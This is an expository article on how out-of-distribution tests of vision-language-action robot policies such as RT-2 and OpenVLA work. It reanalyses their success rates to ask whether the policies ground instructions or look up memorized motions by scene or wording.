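# Out-of-distribution generalization tests of vision-language-action robot policies

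## What these robot policies are, and what a changed test can show

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction such as "put carrot on plate". Researchers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. They then train it to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot, most often operated by a person. They hope the web training will help the robot handle objects, rooms and wordings that don't appear in any demonstration.

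Out-of-distribution tests check that hope. A tester changes the scene, the instruction or the required action so that it differs from what the robot training data cover, runs the policy many times and counts the successes. Each attempt, called a rollout, runs from the start state to success, failure or timeout. A high success count can have more than one explanation. A robot that puts the carrot on the plate in a new kitchen may have located the carrot because the instruction names it. It may equally have repeated a motion it learned for similar scenes or similar instructions, and that motion happened to work in the new kitchen too.

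### From images and words to movement

The name "vision-language-action model" comes from Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *RT-2*, in which Brohan, Brown and colleagues trained existing vision-language models to output robot commands as text. A command has eight parts: a flag that ends the episode, three displacements and three rotations of the gripper, and how far it opens. They divided the range of each continuous part into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a token, one of the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, the model outputs a short string of numbers, which software converts into motion. The cycle then repeats with a new image, one to three times a second for the largest version.

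*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters that follows the same recipe. A vision encoder converts the image into a list of vectors, a small projector maps these into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and Llama 2 produces the tokens for a seven-part action. The model is trained on 970,000 robot episodes with the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the action tokens. Training made 27 passes through the data, compared with the one or two typical for language models, because performance on real robots kept rising until the model correctly predicted more than 95% of the action tokens in its training demonstrations.

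Many later VLAs output continuous numbers instead of tokens, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, as the reference design. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attached a small network, the action expert, to a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters. The action expert produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once, by a method called flow matching. During training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk a and a sample of random noise a₀, and blends them:

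aₜ = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend, the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and learns to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action. At run time, the action expert starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps. Different starting noise can produce different motions, which is useful when people demonstrated more than one good way to do a task.

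These policies are trained to imitate demonstrations, whatever their output format. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the successor to π0, gives the general form of the training objective, which is to maximize the log-likelihood of the demonstrated action given the observation and the instruction. This formula has no term for the task's goal, which affects training only because the person who recorded the demonstration was pursuing it.

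The models are trained first on web data, then on broad robot data (for π0, more than 10,000 hours from many kinds of robot), and finally fine-tuned on a smaller, curated set for the robot and tasks at hand. Some recipes keep web data in the mix throughout so that the model does not lose what it learned from that data. Brohan and his co-authors state that RT-2's physical skills stay within those in the robot data, and that web knowledge only helps the model use them in new ways.

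A test evaluates one checkpoint, a single saved set of weights, and the choice of checkpoint matters. Much of the work on VLA generalization uses checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 130 tabletop and household tasks with 50 demonstrations for each. Several models now succeed on LIBERO about 97% of the time, according to *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026). An object absent from the LIBERO demonstrations may still have appeared in the earlier robot data, and almost certainly appeared on the web.

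### Tasks, and changes to tasks

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a triple: a distribution of start states, an instruction, and a function that takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. This function, the success predicate, is code in simulation and usually a person with a scoring sheet on a real robot. It can show that a carrot ended up on the plate, for example, but not why the arm moved as it did.

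The ★-Gen taxonomy starts from a source task and sorts changes by what they affect. A change is *visual* if it alters the distribution of initial images, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioral* if an expert who always succeeds would have to act differently. If the source task is "put carrot on plate", a new table color is only a visual change, and rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" is only a semantic one. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioral, while changing the instruction to "put carrot in sink" in the same scene is both semantic and behavioral. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini, and naming the zucchini in the instruction, is all three. Using a carrot that looks the same but weighs more is purely behavioral. The labels combine into seven categories, which the taxonomy divides into 22 axes. Its designers tried it out in more than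 1,600 robot trials.

The behavioral label matters most for judging whether a policy follows instructed goals, and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) bases its main distinction on it. A *nuisance perturbation*, such as a paraphrase or a new table color, leaves the source task's actions valid. A *counterfactual perturbation*, such as swapping two objects or naming a new target in the instruction, makes a different action necessary.

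The line between them is a little blurred. Moving the carrot a few centimeters changes the exact motion an expert would make, so ★-Gen counts the move as behavioral. Yet a policy that begins its familiar reach and corrects it using camera images may well succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the required action by its target, its goal and their locations, "abstracting from incidental execution variation". They treat a 10 cm shift as a case where familiar behavior can remain valid.

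The definitions so far compare a test with one source task, but a policy has learned from many. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, compare the test with the entire training set. They call a test in-distribution if some demonstration both looks like it and contains the right actions. A test requires visual generalization if the right actions occur only in scenes that look different, and behavioral generalization if no demonstration contains them. They object that the word "unseen" covers both a kitchen with a new countertop color and a kitchen with a new layout.

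### Three idealized policies

Three simplified accounts are useful for thinking about what a policy might be computing when it succeeds on its source tasks, although a real network need not match any of them exactly.

A *grounded policy* finds what the instruction refers to in the current scene and acts on that. Chen and colleagues write it as π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))), where ℓ is the instruction, r(ℓ) is the thing it refers to, and g(s, r(ℓ)) is that thing as located in scene s. If the instruction refers to a carrot and the carrot moves, the value of g changes, and so does the action.

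An *instruction-keyed lookup* chooses a behavior without using the scene. It finds the demonstrated instruction nearest to the one it is given and performs the behavior that goes with it. This is written π(a | k(ℓ)), where ℓ is the given instruction and k(ℓ) is the nearest demonstrated one.

A *scene-keyed lookup* does the reverse: it recognizes the scene and performs the task demonstrated there, whatever the instruction. The motivation comes from Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, who split a policy's action distribution into two factors:

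P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o).

P(a | o) is the probability of an action a given only the image o, and P(ℓ | a, o) measures how well that action agrees with the instruction ℓ. When the second term has no influence, the policy simply looks up an action for the scene. Fang and colleagues attribute this to how people collect robot data, since a scene permits many tasks but the demonstrations cover only a few of them. According to *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), the image in LIBERO leaves so little uncertainty about the instruction that training encourages policies to ignore the instruction.

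A policy that uses either lookup can still move skillfully, because camera feedback can guide the grasp even after the policy has selected a familiar behavior by the wrong key. The differences show up when a tester changes the task.

| Change to the source task | Grounded policy | Scene-keyed lookup | Instruction-keyed lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the source instruction is still the nearest match |
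| New color, same positions | Succeeds if it still recognizes the object | Succeeds if the source scene is still the nearest match | Succeeds |
| Swapped positions, same instruction | Goes to the object's new place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place |
| New target, same scene | Goes to the new target | Performs the source task | Performs whichever demonstrated task has the nearest instruction |
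| Empty instruction | Has no target; no particular task follows | Performs the source task | Performs the same arbitrary behavior in every scene |

All three can still succeed after a paraphrase or a color change, so a high score on these tests doesn't distinguish between them. With an empty instruction, unlike in the usual test, a high success rate counts against grounding, because completing the source task without any words is evidence that the policy chooses the task from the scene.

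The entries for counterfactual changes give where the robot goes, because a grounded policy can go to the right object and then drop it. Success rates alone don't distinguish dropping the right object from going to the wrong one. Fang and colleagues therefore also report a grounding rate, the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) record where the gripper first closes.

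### A worked example

A hypothetical robot arm can reach left or right for a carrot or a mug, on either a white or a wooden table. People record two kinds of demonstration. In every demonstration, the carrot is on the left and the mug is on the right. At the white table, the instruction is "lift the carrot" and the arm reaches left. At the wooden table, the instruction is "lift the mug" and the arm reaches right.

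A grounded policy fits these data perfectly, but so do two lookups. The scene-keyed lookup uses the rule "left if the table is white, right if it is wood", and the instruction-keyed lookup uses the rule "left for the carrot, right for the mug". The next table shows how all three behave in some tests at the white table.

| Carrot's place | Instruction | Correct reach | Grounded | Scene-keyed | Instruction-keyed |
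|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "pick up the carrot" | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | "lift the carrot" | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Left | "lift the mug" | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| Right | "lift the mug" | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Paraphrasing the instruction does not distinguish between the policies. Swapping the objects makes both lookups fail in the same way, since both send the arm to the carrot's old place. Asking for the mug with nothing moved makes the scene-keyed lookup fail, but the instruction-keyed lookup succeeds because the mug is still where it was in the demonstrations. If the tester swaps the objects and asks for the mug, the scene-keyed lookup succeeds by accident, because the mug is now in the carrot's old place. Identifying the policy therefore requires comparing results across several tests.

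More than three rules fit the demonstrations. Two tables, two arrangements and the two original instructions make eight possible inputs, and the demonstrations determine the answer for two of them. Either answer is possible for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules reproduce the demonstrations without error, and only one of them is correct for all eight inputs.

If the arm has only two places to reach, a single test cannot distinguish three policies. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using more crowded simulated scenes. When they request a different object in a familiar scene, the arm can go to the source task's location, to where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations, or to where that object stands now. If these three locations differ, one rollout distinguishes the policies.

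The table color in the example is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* by dividing what the robot observes into factors that cause the correct action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and factors that do not, such as the background and camera viewpoint. Shortcuts become available when the two groups are statistically dependent in the training data. In a real-robot experiment much like the example, they fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first task.

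A lower training loss cannot rule out lookups on these data, and Chen and colleagues show why for flow matching. Under a squared loss, the best possible prediction is the average of a − a₀ given the network's inputs, which are the noisy action, the time t, the scene and the instruction. If the instruction nearly determines the demonstrated trajectory, replacing the scene and instruction with the key k(ℓ) hardly changes that average, so an instruction-keyed network reaches nearly the same loss as a grounded one. The same reasoning applies to a scene key wherever the scene determines the trajectory. It also applies to policies that output tokens, where the best prediction is the conditional distribution of the tokens.

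This argument shows that training permits a lookup, but a given network may not have learned one. Many solutions fit the training data, and the web training or the architecture may favor the grounded one. Only a test in which the required action changes can show whether the network learned a lookup.

### Why "interpolation" needs a measure of distance

The terms *interpolation* (success on a test that lies among the training examples) and *extrapolation* (success on one that lies beyond them) are of little use until someone states a space and a way to measure distance in it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) take interpolation to mean that a test point falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They argue that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions,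 so image models almost always extrapolate. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) applied the same definition to a different space, the last hidden layer of typical networks, and found most test points inside the hull. He also found that measures of proximity to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

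Choosing a distance is harder still for robots, because it has to combine pictures, words and the state of the arm. Grachev and colleagues define theirs explicitly as a weighted sum of distances between camera images, instructions, robot states, times in the episode and recent histories. Their lookup policy uses this distance to find the 13 nearest moments in the demonstrations, averages the action chunks that followed them, with more weight on the nearer ones, and executes the result. With no policy training, it succeeds in 91.7% of rollouts on LIBERO. Leaving out the instruction lowers success by 27.1 percentage points. Measuring image distance on raw pixels, instead of on features from a pretrained vision network, lowers success to 57.2%. The demonstrations are the same in each case, so these differences come from how distance is measured.

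The result also limits what the unmodified benchmark can show. The lookup uses the scene and instruction together, so it is neither of the idealized ones, but it has no step that locates a named object. Scoring above 90% on LIBERO therefore does not require that step.

A policy given an input between its training examples does not necessarily produce a blend of their actions. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a cup-grasping policy, without language, on 30 demonstrations at evenly spaced positions. They measured how close each new motion was to the nearest demonstrated motion, relative to the gap between the two nearest. When the cup was between training positions, the policy's motion closely matched one of the neighboring demonstrations. Thirty demonstrations are very few, and He and colleagues allow that much larger datasets might produce real blending.

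Even the ranking of changes by distance depends on how distance is measured. Gao, Sadigh and their co-authors compared distances in several embeddings, the internal vectors networks use to represent their inputs. In a family of pick-and-place tasks, VLA embeddings generally placed changes that require new actions farther away than changes in appearance, but embeddings from models without robot training did not. Reports that call a test "far" from the training data should therefore name the embedding used.

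### Mixtures

Real policies may combine the ideal types. The clearest case is π0.5 in the simulated scenes of Zhang and colleagues. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, the arm usually went to the old position, as either lookup would, but in 42 of 200 rollouts it reached the requested object in its new position. To find out why, they separately blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the action inside the network, one through the representation of the image and one directly from the words to the action. On a stricter count that excluded ambiguous reaches, the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64.

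So a single checkpoint contains a grounded component and an instruction-keyed one, and after a swap they direct the arm to different places. They agree in the original scenes, where π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts even with the direct route blocked, so the conflict appeared only when someone moved the target.

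## RT-2 with unseen objects, backgrounds and kitchens

Much of the later work follows the design of Google DeepMind's 2023 tests of RT-2. The team trained a policy on demonstrations from an office kitchen, changed the objects, the background or the whole room, and compared its success rate with those of other policies trained on the same robot data. *Speaking robot* (Vanhoucke, 2023), the public announcement, reports that success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 32% for the earlier model RT-1 to 62% for RT-2. The more than 6,000 trials it cites cover every model and experiment in the project, so each success rate is based on far fewer.

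### The robot data and the familiar tasks

RT-2 learned its movements from demonstrations recorded for RT-1. Over 17 months, people used virtual-reality controllers to steer 13 robots and recorded about 130,000 episodes, mostly at counters built to resemble two real office kitchens (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, *RT-1*, 2022). Each episode has an instruction made of a verb and one or more nouns, such as "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". Of the 735 instructions listed by the RT-2 project, 337 are for moving one object near another, 130 are for picking something up, and only eight are for knocking an object over.

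The test on familiar tasks has 208 items, including 48 for moving objects, 36 for picking them up and 35 for knocking them over. The data contain only eight knocking instructions, so the 35 knocking items must repeat instructions in new arrangements. Object positions, the robot's position and the time of day all vary, so replaying a recorded motion would not be enough. RT-1 succeeded in 92% of these tasks and the two versions of RT-2 in 91% and 93%, so RT-2's web training made no visible difference here.

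RT-1 had succeeded on 76% of the "unseen" instructions in its own tests, but those were new combinations of familiar verbs and objects. RT-2's tests introduced objects that, according to the team, were not in the robot data.

### Six unfamiliar conditions

The two RT-2 models, RT-2-PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) and RT-2-PaLM-E (12 billion), are named after the vision-language models they started from. Brohan and colleagues tested both on unseen objects, backgrounds and environments, with an easy and a hard version of each.

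The easy objects are everyday things such as a banana or a pear, and 6 of the 10 instructions require moving one object near another. The hard objects are odder or more awkward to grasp, such as an egg separator or an octopus toy, but all 21 instructions consist only of "pick" and the object's name. The easy backgrounds appear with mostly familiar objects, while the hard ones combine more varied surfaces with novel objects. The easy environment is a kitchen sink, and the hard one is an office desk with monitors.

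The appendix lists 138 instructions for the six conditions and states that the team ran each between one and five times. The total of "over 280 tasks" presumably includes the repeats. The scores for hard objects are all consistent with one rollout per instruction. For example, 62% is 13 out of 21.

Four other policies trained on the same robot data serve as baselines. RT-1 has 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining. VC-1 and R3M are pretrained image encoders, which the team attached to RT-1's action-producing layers. *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fourth, MOO, which uses a separate vision-language model to find the named object in the first image. MOO marks its position with a single pixel and passes the marked image to an RT-1-style policy.

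| Success rate, % | R3M | VC-1 | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2-PaLI-X | RT-2-PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 45 | 63 | 92 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| Objects, easy | 32 | 34 | 31 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| Objects, hard | 14 | 10 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 |
| Backgrounds, easy | 13 | 13 | 71 | 38 | 96 | 75 |
| Backgrounds, hard | 9 | 3 | 9 | 41 | 48 | 71 |
| Environments, easy | 0 | 0 | 26 | 19 | 63 | 36 |
| Environments, hard | 2 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 35 | 33 |
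| Unseen average | 12 | 10 | 32 | 35 | 62 | 62 |

The bottom row is an unweighted average of the six above it, so 21 attempts at picking things up count as much as 45 different instructions at the sink. Both versions of RT-2 average 62%, but RT-2-PaLI-X is far better at the sink, while RT-2-PaLM-E is better with unfamiliar objects and busy surfaces.

Part of RT-2's lead comes from its resistance to visual distraction. The hard-background test reuses 14 of the 21 objects from the hard-object test, so the two results are roughly comparable. RT-1's success rate falls from 43% with hard objects to 9% with hard backgrounds, while RT-2-PaLM-E's falls only from 76% to 71%. Coping with a patterned tablecloth is useful, but it isn't evidence that a robot uses the instruction, because the tablecloth is only a nuisance perturbation.

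MOO's scores suggest that success rates are not a reliable measure of grounding. MOO has an explicit step that locates the named object, so its design is the closest in the table to the grounded policy of the previous section, yet it averages only 35%.

### What a random picker would score

How to interpret 62% on instructions like "pick catnip toy" depends on what else was on the table, and Brohan and colleagues do not report the number of objects. One clue is a photograph they released with the announcement, which shows four objects in an unseen-object scene: a soda can, a wrist watch, a blue towel and a pink tool. Another is that Stone and colleagues, at the same lab, put two to four distractors in every MOO test, so a pick test had three to five objects.

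A policy that grasps perfectly but chooses at random among four objects would succeed in 25% of rollouts, or between 20% and 33% with three to five objects. RT-2 is clearly above that range. But suppose a policy identifies the named object in a share u of rollouts, picks one of the four at random in the rest, and never fails a grasp. Its success rate is u + (1 − u)/4, which equals RT-2-PaLI-X's 62% when u is about 0.49. On these assumptions, RT-2-PaLI-X would need to use the name in only about half of its attempts, though the true share is probably higher because real grasps do fail.

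Random picking is also a rather weak baseline. A policy that reaches for whatever stands out could succeed on much of the split if the testers tended to name the most conspicuous object. An instruction-keyed lookup would behave this way. It would match "pick catnip toy" to some demonstrated "pick" and let camera feedback guide the gripper to the most conspicuous thing in view. The photograph is somewhat reassuring, because the watch, the blue cloth and (probably) the pink tool are all on the list of hard targets. If the testers had requested each of the four objects in turn from one unchanged scene, a policy that always reached for the same object would have scored 25%. Brohan and colleagues do not report doing this, nor do they report which object the gripper touched when a rollout failed.

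The instructions at the sink are harder to satisfy by luck. Twenty-four of the 45 have the form "move X near Y", and the same Coke can has to go near a mug, a bowl, a cloth, a plate, a spoon or a cup, depending on the instruction. With four objects there are 12 ordered pairs, so a random choice is right about 8% of the time. RT-2-PaLI-X scored 63% over all 45. Assuming each instruction had the same number of runs, it must have completed about half of the other 33 even if it completed all 12 pick instructions. This is better evidence of instruction following than anything in the unseen-object split, though most of the objects are familiar.

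### Symbols, sums and faces

Another set of tests used cards, pictures and indirect descriptions. The team wrote 38 instructions and ran each five times with four policies, testing the policies one after another in the same conditions.

| Success rate, % | Rollouts per policy | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2-PaLM-E | RT-2-PaLI-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 50 | 11 | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Reasoning, all groups | 110 | 10 | 16 | 43 | 46 |
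| Reasoning, math only | 20 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Recognizing people | 30 | 13 | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| Average of the three categories | 190 | 11 | 17 | 40 | 60 |

The symbol tests give the project's strongest evidence of grounding. In one group, the robot had to move a Coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y, and RT-2-PaLI-X succeeded in 14 of 15 rollouts. If the three cards lay on the table together, as the instructions suggest, a policy that looked up a memorized motion by scene alone would go to the same card every time and succeed in at most 5 rollouts. A policy that looked up the motion by instruction would succeed only by luck, because no demonstration has a card as its destination. RT-2-PaLI-X also succeeded in 14 of 15 rollouts in a second group, which used a dog, a heart and a star. It evidently found the place that the words referred to and directed a learned motion there.

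"Move banana to the sum of two plus one" looks like an even better test, because the scene alone doesn't determine where the banana should go. Other instructions in the group send it to the 2, to the answer of three times two, and to the smallest number. Succeeding reliably on all four would rule out both lookups, but the scores are poor. If the whole group used one layout, it had at least three number cards, and a policy that always moved the banana to a random card would succeed in about 7 of 20 rollouts. RT-2-PaLM-E succeeded in 7 and RT-2-PaLI-X in 5. All 5 of RT-2-PaLI-X's successes could have come from "move banana to 2", which needs no arithmetic.

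RT-2 may have chosen the right card more often than its success rate shows and then dropped the banana, but the published totals don't separate wrong choices from handling failures. This also affects the comparison with RT-1, which succeeded once in 20 attempts. That is well below the rate expected from guessing, so RT-1 must usually have failed to bring the banana to any card. Part of RT-2's advantage may therefore come from moving the banana more reliably.

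The other groups fall between these two. RT-2-PaLI-X moved the can to the portrait of the right celebrity (Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise or Snoop Dogg) in 8 of 15 rollouts. A robot that chose among the three portraits at random and never mishandled the can would get 8 or more right about one time in eleven. In the nutrition group, with instructions such as "pick a healthy drink", RT-1 succeeded in 8 of 25 rollouts and RT-2-PaLI-X in 12. RT-1 has little general knowledge to apply to such a request, so its score suggests how often a policy can succeed just by picking up a plausible object. In the logo group, where the robot had to move a cup to a symbol such as Google's or Android's, RT-1 never succeeded and RT-2-PaLI-X succeeded in 13 of 25 rollouts.

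*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later improved on the Taylor Swift test by replacing the portraits with printed emojis, which are common on the web and almost absent from robot data, and by measuring recognition separately from execution. The robot must put a cube on the named one of three cards. A rollout counts as an execution success if the cube ends up on any card. Dividing the overall success rate by the execution rate gives a recognition rate, which would be one third for guessing. The baseline, built like π0, executed well but had a low recognition rate on emojis outside its fine-tuning data. Yet the vision-language model it started from could describe about 89% of those emojis well enough to identify them. Knowledge from the web can therefore be present in the starting network and still fail to guide the arm after robot training.

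### Model size and web data

Brohan and colleagues also varied how they trained RT-2-PaLI-X. A version with 5 billion parameters and no pretraining averaged 9% over the six unfamiliar conditions. Fine-tuning the pretrained weights on robot data alone raised this to 42%. Co-fine-tuning, which mixes web data with robot data throughout, gave 44%. At 55 billion parameters, fine-tuning on robot data alone gave 52% and co-fine-tuning gave 62%.

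The jump from 9% to 42% is the project's clearest evidence that web pretraining matters, because model size and robot data stay the same. But it probably exaggerates the effect. RT-1 averages 32% with less than a hundredth of the parameters and no vision-language pretraining, so the 5-billion-parameter network without pretraining evidently learned poorly from this amount of robot data. That network still reached 46% on the easy backgrounds, which suggests that success on this split depends little on web knowledge.

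Mixing in web data raised average success but did not help in every condition. At 5 billion parameters, it raised success on easy unseen objects from 24% to 60% but lowered success on hard backgrounds from 50% to 29%. At 55 billion, it improved five of the six conditions, and success on hard objects stayed at 62%. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Toyota Research Institute, 2026) provides better evidence that web data protects what the model learned earlier. It compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. Training on robot data alone weakened the underlying model's understanding of images and language, as measured on standard benchmarks. Adding varied vision-language data improved performance on unseen tasks and instruction following.

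RT-2's team also briefly fine-tuned RT-2-PaLM-E to write a short plan before each action. When asked for something to hammer a nail with, it named a rock and went to pick it up. The team gives examples but no success rates. Lin and colleagues tested a similar idea, having the policy write intermediate text and condition its actions on it, and found no improvement in their simulated benchmark.

### Old motions, new destinations

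RT-2 acknowledges that web data taught the robot no new motions but let it apply the ones it had learned in new places. Moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift takes the same grasp, carry and release as moving it near an apple. In the notation of the previous section, web data improves r(ℓ), what the words refer to, and g(s, r(ℓ)), where it is. The mapping from that location to movements still comes from the robot data.

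RT-2's failures fit this account. It did badly at grasping objects by a particular part such as a handle, wiping and using tools, folding towels, and following requests that needed several steps of inference. A smaller version of RT-2, which pushes objects around a board, went to the right object when told to push a marker or a banana. But it had been trained on blocks and lacked the skill to finish the task with the marker, which rolled off the table.

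Vanhoucke's announcement is less precise on this point, saying that RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away trash even though no one trained it to take that action. However, the demonstrated skills include carrying an object to a receptacle and letting go. The web could add the knowledge that an empty chip bag is trash.

Because of this limit, success also shows less about goals. People who want a can in the sink will try another way if the first is blocked, but RT-2's tests never require one. They measure whether the policy can direct a practiced motion to the right place, and the symbol tests show that it sometimes can. None of these tests shows whether anything in the policy tracks the result that the instruction asks for.

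### An uneven comparison with RT-1

"Unseen" in these tests means absent from the robot data. RT-2's web training drew on a collection of about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, filtered to 1 billion, which very likely included Coke cans, Google logos and pictures of Taylor Swift. RT-2 was therefore tested on acting on things that probably appeared in its training data, while many of them were entirely new to RT-1. The comparison measures how much prior exposure to a concept helps, but it doesn't show that RT-2 generalizes better from the same experience. RT-2-PaLM-E had a further advantage. According to a footnote in the paper, PaLM-E's original training included robot images that can resemble those in the generalization tests, though without the low-level actions.

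Some of the objects may not even have been absent from the robot data. Of the 21 hard "unseen" objects, 13 appear in the list of objects that Stone and colleagues used to train MOO, including the egg separator, the wrist watch and the octopus toy. RT-2 used the RT-1 data, and MOO's training set added extra picking demonstrations to that data, so the 13 objects may appear only in the extra demonstrations. Readers cannot check this because Brohan and colleagues published only skills and sample instructions, not a full list of objects. An overlap would matter because robot experience with varied objects has a large effect of its own. When Stone and colleagues cut MOO's training objects from 106 to 16, its success at picking up unseen objects fell from 79% to 19%, although the vision model that located them was unchanged.

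RT-2-PaLI-X is also much larger than RT-1, with about 1,600 times as many parameters. A 5-billion-parameter version trained the same way averages 44%, which is 12 points above RT-1 and 18 below the full-size model. But RT-2-PaLM-E matches the full-size model's 62% with 12 billion parameters, so the starting model and its training data must matter too. The project did not test a small model with RT-2's web knowledge or a well-tuned large model trained without it.

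Outsiders cannot settle these questions by repeating the tests. The Hugging Face entry for Brohan and colleagues' paper links to no released model, and the scenes were set up on the company's premises. Researchers elsewhere could study the recipe only by building their own models, as the OpenVLA team did when it compared its model with RT-2-X, a later version of RT-2.

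## OpenVLA and the systematic retest on the same kitchen tasks

*OpenVLA* released its model's weights and training code in 2024, so outsiders could test the model in ways they couldn't test RT-2. Two teams have tested it on copies of the same kitchen sink. Its developers compared it with three other policies on 17 tasks, and OpenVLA scored 71%. Gao and colleagues, who devised the ★-Gen taxonomy, later used the sink for a benchmark called BridgeV2-★, which changes four source tasks in 55 controlled ways. A version of OpenVLA trained on less robot data succeeded in 34% of the changed tasks.

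### Seventeen tasks at a rebuilt sink

The sink scene comes from BridgeData V2, a public set of demonstrations on a small robot arm called the WidowX. The dataset includes seven tasks recorded at that sink, including "put eggplant into pot" and "put carrot on plate". The OpenVLA team rebuilt the scene at another site and tested each policy on 17 tasks, with ten rollouts per task and the same starting arrangements for every policy.

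The tasks fall into five groups. Visual tasks have new colors, a look-alike pot or extra clutter. Motion tasks put objects in new positions or at a new height, and physical tasks change the objects' size or shape. Semantic tasks use an unfamiliar object or instruction. Language-grounding tasks have two candidate objects in view and an instruction that names one of them.

RT-1-X and Octo are small policies, with 35 and 93 million parameters, that do not start from a vision-language model. RT-2-X is a closed VLA with 55 billion parameters. All four policies learned from parts of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 robot datasets that includes BridgeData V2.

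| Score, % | Rollouts per policy | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 50 | 8 | 29 | 52 | 87 |
| Motion | 20 | 25 | 8 | 55 | 60 |
| Physical | 30 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 77 |
| Semantic | 40 | 26 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
| Language grounding | 30 | 30 | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| All | 170 | 19 | 20 | 51 | 71 |

RT-2-X led only on semantic tasks. The OpenVLA team expected this, because RT-2-X had more web training and continued to train on web data alongside robot data. Their explanation may be right, but the lead was only one point, 15.5 to 14.5 out of 40. A second comparison, on the robot used for RT-2, is also inconclusive. OpenVLA and RT-2-X each succeeded in 29 of 35 rollouts on seven unfamiliar tasks. When asked to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, RT-2-X succeeded three times out of five and OpenVLA twice.

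The semantic group is also a poor measure of the knowledge a policy gains from web data. RT-1-X took the grapes out of the pot in 6 of 10 rollouts, more often than either large model. Nearly every policy failed to lift a roll of white tape, often because it drove the gripper into the hole in the middle, which is a grasping error rather than a language error.

OpenVLA's 20-point overall lead over RT-2-X is partly due to cleaner training data. Every demonstration in the original BridgeData V2 files began with an action of all zeros, so a model trained on them learned to output zeros and freeze. The OpenVLA team removed those steps from its training data but could not retrain RT-2-X, so it always executed RT-2-X's second most likely action. The team considers this workaround worse than retraining on clean data.

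The group labels also leave out a change in the gripper's starting position. In every demonstration at this sink, the gripper starts directly above its target, but in 16 of the 17 tests it starts at a fixed place and has to travel to the object first. The exception is an easy version of the eggplant task. A version of OpenVLA trained only on BridgeData V2 succeeded in 8 of 10 rollouts when the gripper started above the eggplant and in 2 of 10 when it did not. The full model succeeded in all 20. Both eggplant tests are labeled visual, but the harder one also tests whether the policy has learned to reach across a sink, which it could have learned in other scenes.

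### Two objects, two instructions, one scene

The grounding tasks are the best-designed part of the evaluation. In one, the team set out an eggplant and a red bottle and told the robot to put the eggplant in the pot, then restored the same scene and asked for the bottle instead. The team did this from five starting arrangements, and repeated the procedure with cheese and a chili pepper, and with a blue cup and a pink cup.

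A policy that looked up its actions by scene alone would do the same thing whichever object the instruction named, so it could earn at most half the points. OpenVLA earned 27 of 30 points and RT-2-X earned 25.5.

These scores understate how often the policies chose the right object, because a robot that moved toward it but did not finish the task earned half a point. OpenVLA's lowest score, 7.5 out of 10, requires at least eight rollouts in which it moved toward the right object. Over the three tasks, OpenVLA must have done so in at least 28 of 30 rollouts and RT-2-X in at least 27. This is strong evidence that both policies use the instruction to choose a target.

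It is weaker evidence against a policy that looks up a stored motion for each instruction. Each stored motion would have to happen to end at the right object in a rebuilt scene, which seems unlikely for most of these phrases. But the team does not report whether the two objects ever swapped places, which would have tested this possibility directly.

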